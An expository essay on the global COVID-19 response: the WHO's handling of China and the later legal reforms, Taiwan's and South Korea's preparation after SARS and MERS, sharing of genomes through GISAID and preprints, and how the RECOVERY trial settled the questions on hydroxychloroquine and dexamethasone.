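Gay Pages' *Global Covid-19 failures flag the need for a WHO overhaul* (2021) recounts that US President Donald Trump accused the WHO of coddling China and allowing it to conceal the origin of the virus, and that he threatened to withhold funding. Some evidence supports the milder charge that the WHO was deferential. On 14 January it tweeted a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people. On 30 January its Emergency Committee praised China's "commitment to transparency" and asked the world to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". By then the police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, and a Wuhan laboratory had sequenced nearly all of the virus's genome nine days before anyone published one.

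The WHO's defenders reply that it depended on China for almost everything it knew about the disease. Later in 2020, journalists obtained recordings of internal meetings in which WHO officials complained about how little China was sharing, even as the organization praised China in public. On this view, the WHO praised China to gain access, and the praise did secure some. A joint mission toured China from 16 to 24 February and reported that the lockdown and other measures had rapidly reduced transmission, which other governments badly needed to know.

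The organization had been bolder during SARS in 2003, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, then its Director-General, openly criticized China and advised travelers to avoid Hong Kong and the neighboring province of Guangdong. The Independent Panel notes that the Regulations of 2005 later added conditions the Director-General must meet before acting, so a treaty that governments meant to strengthen the system also slowed the Director-General down.

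The WHO's need for access to Wuhan explains its praise of China better than it explains its cautious advice to the rest of the world. In January the WHO did warn that the virus might spread between people, and it told health workers how to protect themselves. But the Panel argues that it could also have told governments to assume such spread until the evidence showed otherwise, as would be prudent with any new respiratory infection. The WHO could have given that advice without access to Wuhan. The advice might have harmed the talks over a visit, but the resulting visit lasted two days and began on the day Chinese experts confirmed human-to-human transmission on television, so the WHO gave up more in January than it gained. Its alleged deference to China explains much less about February, when governments had its emergency declaration and did not act on it.

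The official reviews disagreed about whether to blame the rules or the people applying them. The Independent Panel concluded that the Regulations constrain rapid action and favor inaction. According to *Functioning of the International Health Regulations during COVID-19* (Okwo-Bele, 2021), a separate review committee of 20 experts placed more weight on poor implementation. Its 40 recommendations included giving the office in each country that communicates with the WHO enough seniority and legal authority to do its job. Both reviews can be right about different months, since the confidentiality rules and the lack of an intermediate alert level slowed the WHO in January, but the rules did not stop governments from testing more people or preparing their hospitals in February.

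### The law since 2020

The World Health Assembly amended the Regulations in 2024. WHO (2024) notified governments of the changes on 19 September that year, and the changes took effect for most countries twelve months later. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

- It is spreading widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
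- It is exceeding what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and better coordinated international action, involving whole governments and societies.

In January 2020 the Emergency Committee asked for a level below the existing alarm, so that the WHO could issue a warning without declaring a full emergency. Governments later added a level above it instead. The new level addresses the confusion of February 2020, when people did not realize that the WHO had already declared its highest alarm. It may also indirectly help a divided committee, if the old alarm comes to serve as the middle level.

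The amendments also created a mechanism to coordinate funding, according to a World Health Assembly resolution. The amended text, reproduced by the Council of the EU, keeps the duty to notify within 24 hours. The Independent Panel had wanted the WHO to be able to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to enter any country at short notice, but governments granted neither power.

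On 20 May 2025 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding. It will bind only countries that ratify it, and only after 60 have done so. The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, vaccine mandates or travel bans. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains.

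Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In July 2026 negotiators still had not agreed on how to enforce that access. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries wanted users to be able to download sequences anonymously. Poorer countries objected because they would then be unable to identify which companies owed them vaccines.

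The September round also ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account from an advocacy group that follows the talks, reports that delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and what a country must do after detecting one. Some saw no reason to rush. Member states now aim to have the annex ready for the May 2027 Assembly, more than seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

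The United States will probably not take part. Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after formal notice. His administration also rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025. The country had been the WHO's largest government donor. The WHO has no way to punish its members that is comparable to their power to leave or withhold money.

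### What the WHO contributed

The WHO did some things that no single government was well placed to do. It alerted every government eight days before any country outside China confirmed a case. Three weeks after the outbreak became public, it had health officials from China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand brief the same committee. With the United Nations, it set up a supply system that, according to the Independent Panel, eventually channeled half of the essential supplies reaching low- and middle-income countries. It also helped launch COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines. This help mattered most to governments that had few laboratories, little outbreak intelligence of their own and no buying power.

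The WHO warned every government reasonably quickly, but it was a weak coordinator because its warnings left each one to decide what to do. Some places began screening arrivals almost as soon as the news from Wuhan became public, while many others that received the same alerts waited until March.

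## Acting early in Taiwan and South Korea after SARS and MERS

Taiwan started checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day its health agency emailed the WHO and three weeks before it found its first case. South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020 and had private laboratories testing for the virus 18 days later. Both governments had struggled with an earlier coronavirus, SARS in Taiwan and MERS in South Korea, and had rewritten their laws afterward. National command mattered in both countries, but it relied on companies, hospitals and local governments that mostly knew in advance what officials would ask of them.

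### What SARS changed in Taiwan

For six weeks in 2003, Taiwan seemed to have SARS under control. By 14 April it had 23 probable cases, all in people infected abroad, and the only known spread was to one health worker and three household contacts, according to *Control Measures for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS) in Taiwan* (Twu, Chen and colleagues, 2003). Then a laundry attendant at a municipal hospital in Taipei kept working after falling ill. *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan* (McDonald, Simor and colleagues, 2004) attributes at least 137 probable cases to contact with him or the hospital, including 45 among health workers. Patients transferred from the hospital then carried the virus to others. Taiwan ended up with 668 probable cases, more than half connected with health care. McDonald and colleagues count 72 deaths, while *Learning From Each Other in the Management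 of Natural Disaster and COVID-19* gives 181.

Slow classification made the hospital outbreaks worse. *SARS Outbreak, Taiwan, 2003* (Hsieh, Chen and Hsu, 2004) found that most infected people were in the hospital with symptoms before officials reclassified them from suspected to probable cases. Some probably infected others while they waited. *The National Health Command Center* (Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2020) acknowledges that the government also had no way to coordinate its agencies.

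Taiwan's legislators responded to SARS by amending the Communicable Disease Control Act. The health ministry can now set up a Central Epidemic Command Center with the cabinet's approval. The center's commander supervises and coordinates the epidemic work of central agencies, local governments, state-owned companies and private organizations. A permanent facility for the center opened on 18 January 2005. The Act also has an open category for any disease that the ministry expects to affect public health substantially, so officials can use the law against a new disease before they know much about it.

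Taiwan also gained practice by opening a command center for the Zika virus on 2 February 2016. Taiwan Today's *Zika virus prevention measures upped in Taiwan* (2016) lists the national health insurance agency among the agencies the center coordinated. Four years later, the government relied heavily on that agency's records in its COVID-19 response.

### Taiwan from January to March 2020

The early dates below come mostly from *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* and a list by Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

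- 31 December 2019: Health officers begin checking passengers on board flights from Wuhan.
- 5 January 2020: Officials start testing recent visitors to Wuhan who have a fever or respiratory symptoms for 26 known viruses.
- 15 January: Taiwan CDC lists the new disease under the Act's open category.
- 20 January: The government activates the command center, a day before Taiwan finds its first case.
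- 23 January: Taiwan suspends flights to Wuhan.
- 7 February: Taiwan bars foreigners who have been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao in the past 14 days, as *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation* records.

The first three steps came before Chinese officials confirmed that the virus passed between people. Taiwan had also sent two experts to Wuhan in early January, according to *Effectiveness of Epidemic Preventive Policies and Hospital Strategies in Combating COVID-19 Outbreak*. It was acting on suspicion, and it would have lost little from the early steps if the suspicion had been wrong.

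On 25 January the command center told the insurance agency, which covers nearly everyone in Taiwan, to show doctors which patients had recently been in Hubei province. The immigration agency, part of a different ministry, held the travel records. The insurance agency ran MediCloud, an online system where doctors look up patients' medical histories. By 27 January it had connected MediCloud to the travel records, according to *Doctors will be alerted by the NHI MediCould System* (2020) from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. From then on, a patient's summary page showed a recent trip to Hubei even if the patient forgot or preferred not to mention it, as Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration describes. By 27 February doctors could see a patient's complete international travel history.

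The alerts let Taiwan test a small number of well-chosen people, while South Korea relied on mass testing. Taiwan's approach worked best while most infections came from abroad. A travel alert would have missed the laundry attendant in 2003, who seems to have caught SARS at work. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the agency later added warnings about patients' occupations, contacts and links to clusters. These would have covered a case like his better.

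Masks were a harder problem because there weren't enough of them. *Name-based rationing system for purchases of masks to be launched* (Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2020) set out Taiwan's plan to ration them from 6 February. Anyone with an insurance card could buy two masks a week at one of 6,505 pharmacies, on days that depended on the last digit of their ID number. Each pharmacy would have 200 adult masks. If pharmacies received that many every day, they could serve about 4.5 million of Taiwan's roughly 20 million adults each week. Rationing distributed the masks more fairly, but manufacturers had to make more to end the shortage.

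The mask rationing plan had flaws that officials fixed fairly quickly. The version announced on 3 February left out about 50,000 foreign nationals without insurance cards, according to Eye on Taiwan's *Foreign nationals without NHI cards left out of mask rationing plan*. The government included them on 5 February, the day before sales began. It then found that people with daytime jobs couldn't queue at pharmacies. On 12 March it started a trial of online orders for pickup at convenience stores, and Taipei Times reported that officials would review the system every week.

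### What MERS changed in South Korea

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman returned from the Middle East with MERS and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected it. During the outbreak, the public did not know which hospitals were safe. There were 186 cases and 38 deaths, and authorities quarantined 16,693 people, according to IFLR's *Facing Covid-19*. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (HyunJung Kim, 2022) reports that five patients infected 153 of the 186.

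Testing lagged behind the outbreak too. Park, Kim and Lee (2025), who work for the country's disease agency, write in *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* that the agency did every test itself until 30 May. Seventeen laboratories run by local governments then joined, followed by five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. No company had an approved MERS test, so private laboratories had to use products meant only for research. Officials lost time working out which ones they could trust.

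A special committee of the National Assembly held nine hearings that summer, and the government made three changes that mattered in 2020.

After MERS, South Korea strengthened its disease agency, known at the time as the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC), and gave it an emergency operations center with full-time epidemiologists on duty around the clock. The budget for contagious diseases and quarantine more than doubled from about $59 million to $137 million in 2016, according to *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes*.

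The government also created an emergency route for approving test kits. A company normally must complete full clinical trials before it can sell a kit, but in a declared emergency the regulator can let laboratories use one that has passed a shorter evaluation.

Finally, the Assembly expanded the government's access to personal data. In *Lessons for America*, Brian Kim (2020) explains that the health minister can obtain the phone locations of patients and of people "likely to be infected" without a warrant. Together with an older provision, this also gave contact tracers access to credit card histories and surveillance footage. The ministry must also promptly publish where patients have been, because the government had lost much of the public's trust through secrecy in 2015. Officials must notify the people they track and destroy the data when the work is done.

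South Korea's reforms were incomplete. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, the country had not built the specialized infectious-disease hospitals that experts wanted, and the KCDC still answered to the health ministry. The KCDC became more independent only in September 2020.

### South Korea's tests, from one kit to thousands a day

On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies away from their Lunar New Year holidays to a meeting at Seoul's train station. They promised quick approval of test kits and told the companies to hurry, The Japan Times (2020) reported. The KCDC invited applications the next day and published its own test method on 29 January for companies to work from. Reviewers compared each kit with the agency's test. Only Kogene Biotech's kit performed well enough at first, and the regulator authorized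 it on 4 February. Three days later, 47 medical institutions that had completed training and passed a proficiency test began using it.

Because officials had invited more than 20 companies, they did not have to guess which would succeed. They authorized a second kit on 12 February and two more on 27 February. By May, six authorized manufacturers could together make enough kits to test about 150,000 people a day, according to South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's *K-Quarantine Testing Reagents in the Post-Corona Era* (2020).

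It is less clear how quickly this became mass testing. Park and colleagues write that private laboratories raised capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. But Asia Economy's *Changes in Medical Guidelines to Allow Testing Without Traveling to China* reported at the time that testing would rise to 2,000 and still fall short of demand. Bulletins from the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fit the newspaper's report better. Its *The updates on novel Coronavirus in Korea* (2020) shows that it had tested 885 people by 6 February, and its bulletin a week later gives 5,797, an increase of about 700 a day. By 25 February South Korea had tested more than 35,000 people, so mass testing took roughly five weeks from the first case.

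South Korea also needed some luck. Commercial laboratories had joined testing about two weeks after the first confirmed case in 2015, and they joined no sooner in 2020. But in 2020 they had an authorized kit, and the largest cluster had not yet appeared. On 18 February the KCDC reported a patient connected with the Shincheonji Church in Daegu. Within two days authorities began testing the church's roughly 9,000 local members, and about 40 percent of those tested by 10 March were positive. Daily new cases nationwide peaked at 909 and had fallen to 87 by 18 March. If the church outbreak had come in late January, the same preparations would have been too late to catch it early.

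### What preparation saved

South Korea's experience with Zika is the most direct evidence that practice sped up its response to COVID-19. When the KCDC first used the emergency route to bring in private laboratories in 2016, it needed about 60 days to authorize kits and recruit laboratories. Park and colleagues report that the same steps took ten days in 2020. The agency could reuse its evaluation procedure, its rules for choosing laboratories and much of the test chemistry. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because South Korea had only 14 Zika cases between March and October 2016 and officials had less reason to hurry. But urgency alone could not have produced a tested approval procedure in ten days.

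Emergency powers alone weren't enough to get people tested quickly. HyunJung Kim notes that before COVID-19 only South Korea and the United States had laws for emergency authorization, and both authorized their first test on 4 February. By 8 February, laboratories were complaining that a component of the American test, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave inconclusive results. Most had no alternative, because the declaration of a health emergency had tightened the rules for tests that hospitals and universities developed themselves. The Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, did not relax those rules until 29 February. By 25 February the United States had tested only 425 cases, according to a congresswoman whom Kim quotes.

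The regulator's commissioner argued that wildly inaccurate tests would be worse than none. This is a serious argument, and South Korean officials also worried about accuracy. They checked early results against the government's own tests and kept inspecting laboratories that made errors. The American rules did not prevent a faulty test, because the government itself produced it.

Kim attributes the difference to the events that prompted each law. The United States wrote its law after the 2001 anthrax mailings, mainly so that officials could hand out drugs after an attack. South Korea wrote its rules after MERS to find infected people quickly. Testing was also more centralized in the federal United States than in unitary South Korea. In February 2020 the United States depended on one national supplier for its tests, while South Korea had invited competing suppliers and was using dozens of laboratories.

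Taiwan's success in linking records within two days supports the same conclusion, though there is no earlier attempt to compare it with. When the emergency began, officials in both countries already knew who could give orders and whose records they could use, and South Korea also had suppliers who knew how to get a product approved. Other governments had to settle some of these questions while cases were doubling.

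### Who carried out the response

In both countries the national government set priorities and rules, but others carried out much of the response. In Taiwan, local authorities write and carry out disease-control plans with guidance from the national government (Ministry of Health and Welfare, *2024 Taiwan Health and Welfare Report*). Postal workers delivered rationed masks to pharmacies, and Chunghwa Telecom built the online ordering system. Volunteer programmers used the government's published stock figures to map pharmacies that still had masks.

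South Korea left more decisions to local officials and the private sector. Cities opened drive-through testing sites, and Daegu's officials announced that they would test every member of the church. A provincial governor used powers granted by laws passed after MERS to seize the church's membership list. Private developers used the published movements of patients to build apps that warned users when they were within 100 meters of a place a patient had visited. Samsung and LG lent training facilities for use as treatment centers. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports that 15 such centers admitted more than 3,000 patients within three weeks in March.

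Taiwan's response was more centralized than South Korea's, though neither was purely central. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* describes local governments and hospitals looking to the central government for guidance. South Korea had several features of polycentric governance, including local governments with their own legal powers and shared standards for laboratories. The South Korean government declined to use emergency law, partly because, according to Verfassungsblog, ordinary law already let the heads of local governments designate hospitals for infectious patients.

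### Other explanations

Both places did well in the first year. *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19* (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports 440 cases and 7 deaths in Taiwan by 6 June 2020. South Korea had 12,799 confirmed cases by the end of June, but *Lessons learned and lessons missed* (Kontis, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) found no detectable change in the country's overall mortality between February 2020 and February 2021. Preparation may not fully explain these results.

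Geography helped, since Taiwan is an island and South Korea's only land border is closed. But South Korea did not ban all travelers from China. From 28 January it screened everyone arriving from the mainland, which some South Korean experts thought too lenient. Closed borders therefore can't explain South Korea's low death toll, although they may explain much of why Taiwan had so few cases.

Taiwan's government also had political reasons to doubt reports from Beijing, which may explain its visit to Wuhan and its early flight checks. South Korea had less political conflict with China but still sent its own investigator there on 23 January. Distrust can make officials pay attention sooner, but it does not by itself provide a database or a working test.

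Mask-wearing is the weakest alternative explanation for how early Taiwan and South Korea acted. Many people in both countries wore masks willingly, which probably slowed the virus. In February 2020, however, Taiwan's command center told healthy people and students that they didn't need masks and should leave them for others. South Korea's mask market grew from 0.67 trillion won in 2015 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in 2020, but the later figure presumably includes demand caused by the pandemic.

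Public acceptance of surveillance is harder to separate from preparation, because South Korea's response depended on that acceptance. One resident reportedly received more than 900 phone alerts in four days, some about neighbors' private lives. Brian Kim doubts that American constitutional law would allow warrantless collection on this scale. Verfassungsblog (2020) criticizes the South Korean law for never defining who counted as "suspected of infection". *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* raises a similar concern about the wide discretion Taiwan's Act gives officials, but accepts that the measures mostly worked and had majority support. A government could copy these laws in advance, but its courts or citizens might still reject them.

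A bad outbreak does not guarantee a good response to the next one. The Toronto area had 375 probable and suspected SARS cases in 2003, 72 percent of them connected with health care, and 44 deaths. Canada created a national public health agency afterward. Even so, the early wave of COVID-19 hit the country hard. Kontis and colleagues found that more than half of its excess deaths in the first pandemic year came before June 2020. Memory of an epidemic seems to help most when a government turns it into procedures and then uses them, but two successes and one disappointment are too few to establish how much it helps.

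### Vaccines and the 2022 waves

South Korea's preparation was narrower than it looked in the spring of 2020. HyunJung Kim explains that the emergency authorization route was part of the rules for medical devices, so it covered test kits but not vaccines. The United States, by contrast, was slow with testing but authorized vaccines quickly. South Korea began vaccinating on 26 February 2021, eleven weeks after the United Kingdom. It ordered vaccines late because low case numbers made waiting seem safe, and this probably contributed to the delay at least as much as the law did.

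The delay did more harm in Taiwan. A local outbreak began in May 2021, when only about 1 percent of the population had received a first dose. Recorded deaths rose from 12 to about 850 by the end of the year, and the government relied partly on vaccines donated by Japan and the United States.

The Omicron variant then spread too fast for either strategy. In March 2022 South Korea reported more than 600,000 cases in a single day, far more than contact tracers could follow. During that year its total recorded deaths rose from under 6,000 to more than 30,000, and Taiwan's passed 15,000. Even so, by the end of 2022 each had recorded about a fifth as many deaths per person as the United States. Most of their residents had been vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus, though many of Taiwan's oldest people had not had all their doses when Omicron arrived.

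## Sharing genome sequences, preprints and trial results

South Korea could ask companies for test kits in January 2020 because the virus's genome was already public. Laboratories, hospitals, journals and websites in dozens of countries each decided what to study and when to publish, with nobody in charge. This worked very well for spreading information, fairly well for catching mistakes, and badly for testing drugs, where a few large, coordinated trials produced most of the useful answers.

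### The first public genome

The virus's genome, its complete set of genetic instructions, is about 30,000 chemical letters long. Laboratories use it to design tests specific to the virus, and vaccine developers use the part that encodes the spike protein on the virus's surface.

Several Chinese laboratories had the genome well before they published it, according to Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). Vision Medicals, a commercial company, had pieced together most of it by 27 December 2019. Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full genome on 2 January, and two other government laboratories and a Shanghai team under Zhang Yongzhen had it by 5 January. But the National Health Commission, China's top medical authority, had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission.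 Officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time so that the results would be consistent. Laboratories could have continued these sensible checks after publication, with help from abroad.

Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who worked with Zhang's team, posted the sequence on virological.org, a website where researchers share notes on pathogens, without waiting for the authorities. His post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), is dated 10 January, while Associated Press gives 11 January, probably because of time zones. Holmes listed Wuhan's disease-control center and an institute of the national disease-control center among the collaborators, so the release did not come only from outsiders defying the state. On 12 January, the national center, the Wuhan Institute of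 Virology and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences hurried to publish their own sequences. The same day, officials ordered Zhang's laboratory in Shanghai to close for "rectification". According to Associated Press' *Toxic*, as early as 6 January health officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who sequenced the virus.

Other countries used the genome almost immediately. Scientists at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok had already found a new coronavirus in a traveler from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Thailand confirmed the case on 13 January. The same day, the WHO published a test protocol from a laboratory in Berlin, whose researchers had started designing it from the genomes of related viruses, and the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the sequence for their vaccine. The first volunteer received a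 dose on 16 March.

The Associated Press cites Chinese data suggesting that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. At that rate, it grew about fivefold in the nine days between the first complete sequencing of the genome and the first publication of a sequence. Immediate publication would not have prevented all of that growth, because countries still had to produce and use tests, but it would have given them nine more days to do so.

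The order held for about a week. Secrecy then failed when a single holder of the information released it, as had happened with the hospital notices leaked in December.

### GISAID and its rules

Scientists shared later genomes mainly through two databases. GenBank, which the US government runs and which exchanges data with partners in Europe and Japan, lets anyone download sequences anonymously and reuse them. GISAID, a nonprofit database, gives access only to users who identify themselves and accept its terms.

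GISAID grew out of efforts to share bird flu sequences. In 2006 the Italian virologist Ilaria Capua urged colleagues to release theirs, but some feared that others would use the data to publish papers first. Peter Bogner, who had no previous experience in public health, read about her appeal and helped to found and fund GISAID, as EncycloReader recounts. It launched in 2008. Contributors keep their rights in the data, and users may not pass the sequences on to people who haven't signed GISAID's agreement. These terms address the fear that a better-equipped laboratory elsewhere will get the credit for sampling done by a laboratory in a poor country.

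The rules seem to have attracted contributors. Science's *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences* reported in March 2021 that the collection held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries. By 31 January 2026 it held 17.6 million. GISAID (2026) also calculates that the average country or territory shares 90 percent of its sequences only through GISAID. This suggests that many governments would share less, or at least more slowly, if GenBank were the only choice. It doesn't mean that 90 percent of all sequences are exclusive to GISAID, because the average appears to count Niger, with 415 sequences, the same as countries that submitted millions.

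The drawback is that one organization decides who can use most of the world's data and on what terms. Hinrichs, who builds family trees of the virus at the University of California, Santa Cruz, lost access to two data files in late 2020. She had to download sequences 10,000 at a time instead, and her trees fell behind. A dozen scientists described problems with GISAID to *Science*. In 2023 the magazine reported that researchers suspected a GISAID representative called Steven Meyers was an alter ego of Bogner. GISAID responded by promising a fair appeals process, according to the *South China Morning Post*. *The Atlantic* reported in March 2023, as recounted by *The Hindu*, that people affiliated with China's disease-control center had posted genetic data from the Wuhan market on GISAID, but the data soon disappeared from view.

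The conflict was most severe over Nextstrain, a project that publishes evolutionary trees of the virus. On 1 October 2025 GISAID stopped updating the data feed that Nextstrain had used since early in the pandemic. Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) explains that the project's other trees, built from GenBank data, continue but cover fewer regions because many countries submit sequences mainly to GISAID.

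GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) defends ending this feed and three others. It accuses one researcher of sharing login details and another of running a dashboard through which anyone could anonymously download data on more than 17 million viruses. If true, these were serious breaches of the promise made to contributors. GISAID's reason for cutting off Nextstrain was weaker. It argued that people had mostly stopped downloading the regional data packages that the developer prepared. Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, reply that the packages were a byproduct of the feed, never its purpose, citing emails from 2020. GISAID had also offered to produce the data for Nextstrain's 56 trees itself, an offer it says the developer accepted and then dropped.

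Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, and no independent body judges the dispute. When one of the four developers appealed, GISAID's own Compliance Board upheld GISAID's decision. This arrangement doesn't meet Vincent Ostrom's condition that another body settle conflicts between independent centers.

Some scientists have instead built a competitor, Pathoplexus, an open-source database for sharing genomes of Ebola, measles, mpox and other viruses, though not of influenza or the virus that causes COVID-19. In September 2026, Pathoplexus (2026) announced that it would also accept raw reads, the unprocessed output of sequencing machines, which let others check how a team assembled its genome. Governments face the same choice between anonymous access and contributors' rights in the unfinished pathogen-access annex.

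### Preprints

A preprint is a manuscript posted online before peer review. Staff at a preprint server usually screen it within days, whereas life science journals take about six months from submission to acceptance. Zhang and Holmes's own analysis of the genome, *Complete genome characterisation of a novel coronavirus* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), first appeared as a preprint in late January.

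*The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 19,000 publications on COVID-19 by the end of April 2020, about 35 percent of them preprints. By the end of October the total had passed 125,000, and the share of preprints had fallen to about 25 percent. Researchers posted 10,232 of these preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, the main servers for biology and medicine. They had posted 78 preprints about Zika on bioRxiv during the whole Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016.

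Most COVID-19 research still went straight to journals. *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC* found that only 2 to 7 percent of COVID-19 journal articles published from 2020 to 2023 had first appeared as preprints. Journals also accepted papers faster. *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links* cites a median of six days from submission to acceptance for COVID-19 papers early in the pandemic. Studies that did start as preprints were typically public about two months before journal publication, which is a long time when cases double every few days. Fraser and colleagues report a median gap of 68 days, compared with 116 days for preprints on other subjects.

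Sharing preprints risks spreading poor research. The preprint that drew the quickest correction was posted on 31 January 2020 and claimed an "uncanny similarity" between parts of the new virus and HIV, which fed rumors that someone had engineered the virus. Scientists strongly criticized the analysis in public comments, and the authors withdrew it within three days. By the end of October, it was still the fourth most tweeted COVID-19 preprint, with 16,608 tweets, and 102 news articles had covered it. Other scientists corrected the claim faster than a journal would have, but many people who saw it probably never saw the correction.

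Most preprints changed little by the time journals published them. Liam Brierley and other researchers compared preprint abstracts from early 2020 with the published versions. The conclusions had changed in some way in about 17 percent of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7 percent of the others, usually without altering the main message. The comparison leaves out preprints that never reached a journal, which are presumably worse on average.

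Officials used preprints cautiously. Fraser and colleagues collected 81 policy documents from the WHO, the EU's disease-control agency and the British Parliament's science office, and 52 of them cited at least one preprint. Preprints typically made up less than a fifth of the citations in those documents.

### Hydroxychloroquine

In March 2020 the French microbiologist Didier Raoult and his colleagues reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, helped patients clear the virus. Their study had 36 patients and was not randomized. They left six treated patients out of the analysis, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. A journal accepted the paper a day after receiving it. On 28 March the US Food and Drug Administration authorized emergency use of the drug. Two days later a team in Wuhan posted a preprint of a small randomized trial with a favorable result,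 and it became the fifth most cited COVID-19 preprint of the following months.

A mistake in the opposite direction followed. On 22 May *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of some 96,000 patients that associated the drug with more deaths. The data came from Surgisphere, a little-known company. Three days later the WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial. Researchers quickly spotted implausible figures, including more COVID-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere refused to let auditors see the underlying data, and the journal retracted the paper on 4 June. The WHO had resumed the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial the day before.

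Within days, unpaid critics found problems that peer review at a famous journal had missed. In this case, dispersed criticism worked better than review by a trusted journal. But the critics could only show that the paper was unreliable. Determining whether the drug worked required a large randomized trial.

When the *Lancet* paper appeared, the independent monitoring committee of the British RECOVERY trial looked at the trial's own data and found no reason to stop. On 5 June the investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit. In their final figures, 27.0 percent of patients who received it died within 28 days, against 25.0 percent of those who received usual care. The American regulator withdrew its authorization of the drug on 15 June, 11 weeks after granting it.

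The trial result then drew attention comparable to the original claim's. In Fraser and colleagues' study, RECOVERY's preprint on hydroxychloroquine had received 17,534 tweets by October, compared with 14,614 for the favorable Wuhan preprint. Enthusiasm for the drug persisted anyway. The journal that had published Raoult's paper retracted it only in December 2024.

### Thousands of trials and one simple protocol

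The news site STAT counted more than 1,200 COVID-19 trials registered by the summer of 2020, about one in six of which involved hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine. Many had planned enrollments of fewer than 100 patients. In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration examined nearly 2,900 trial arms (groups of patients assigned to a particular treatment) and found that only about 5 percent belonged to trials that were randomized and large enough to give a clear answer.

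In the RECOVERY trial, by contrast, 176 organizations in the National Health Service (NHS) followed one protocol (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). A doctor filled in a short web form about the patient, and the website randomly assigned one of the available and suitable treatments. Staff filled in one more form when the patient left the hospital or died, or after 28 days. Much of the remaining information came from routine health records. The trial compared several drugs at once, so the investigators could drop a treatment when they had an answer and add another without starting a new trial. The UK's chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part instead of trying unproven drugs on their own.

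Between 19 March and 8 June 2020, RECOVERY enrolled 11,303 patients. It assigned 2,104 of them to dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and compared them with 4,321 who received usual care. Doctors had disagreed about steroids for years, and many guidelines advised against them for COVID-19. Deaths within 28 days fell from 25.7 percent to 22.9 percent, but the effect depended on how sick patients were when they joined:

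| Breathing support at the start | Died with dexamethasone | Died with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients treated. There was no sign that it helped patients who could breathe unaided, and their higher death rate on the drug could be due to chance. Doctors therefore learned which patients to give it to.

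The investigators needed many patients to detect this. With 150 patients in each group and about a quarter of them dying, chance can move the difference between the groups by ten percentage points in either direction. The overall difference in RECOVERY was under three points. *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* describes CoDEX, a Brazilian trial of dexamethasone with 299 patients in intensive care. Those given the drug had more days alive and off a ventilator, 6.6 against 4.0, but the trial could not show a difference in deaths. In another trial, of a related steroid, 37.1 percent of patients died with the drug and 38.2 percent with a placebo, which is compatible with a useful benefit or with none.

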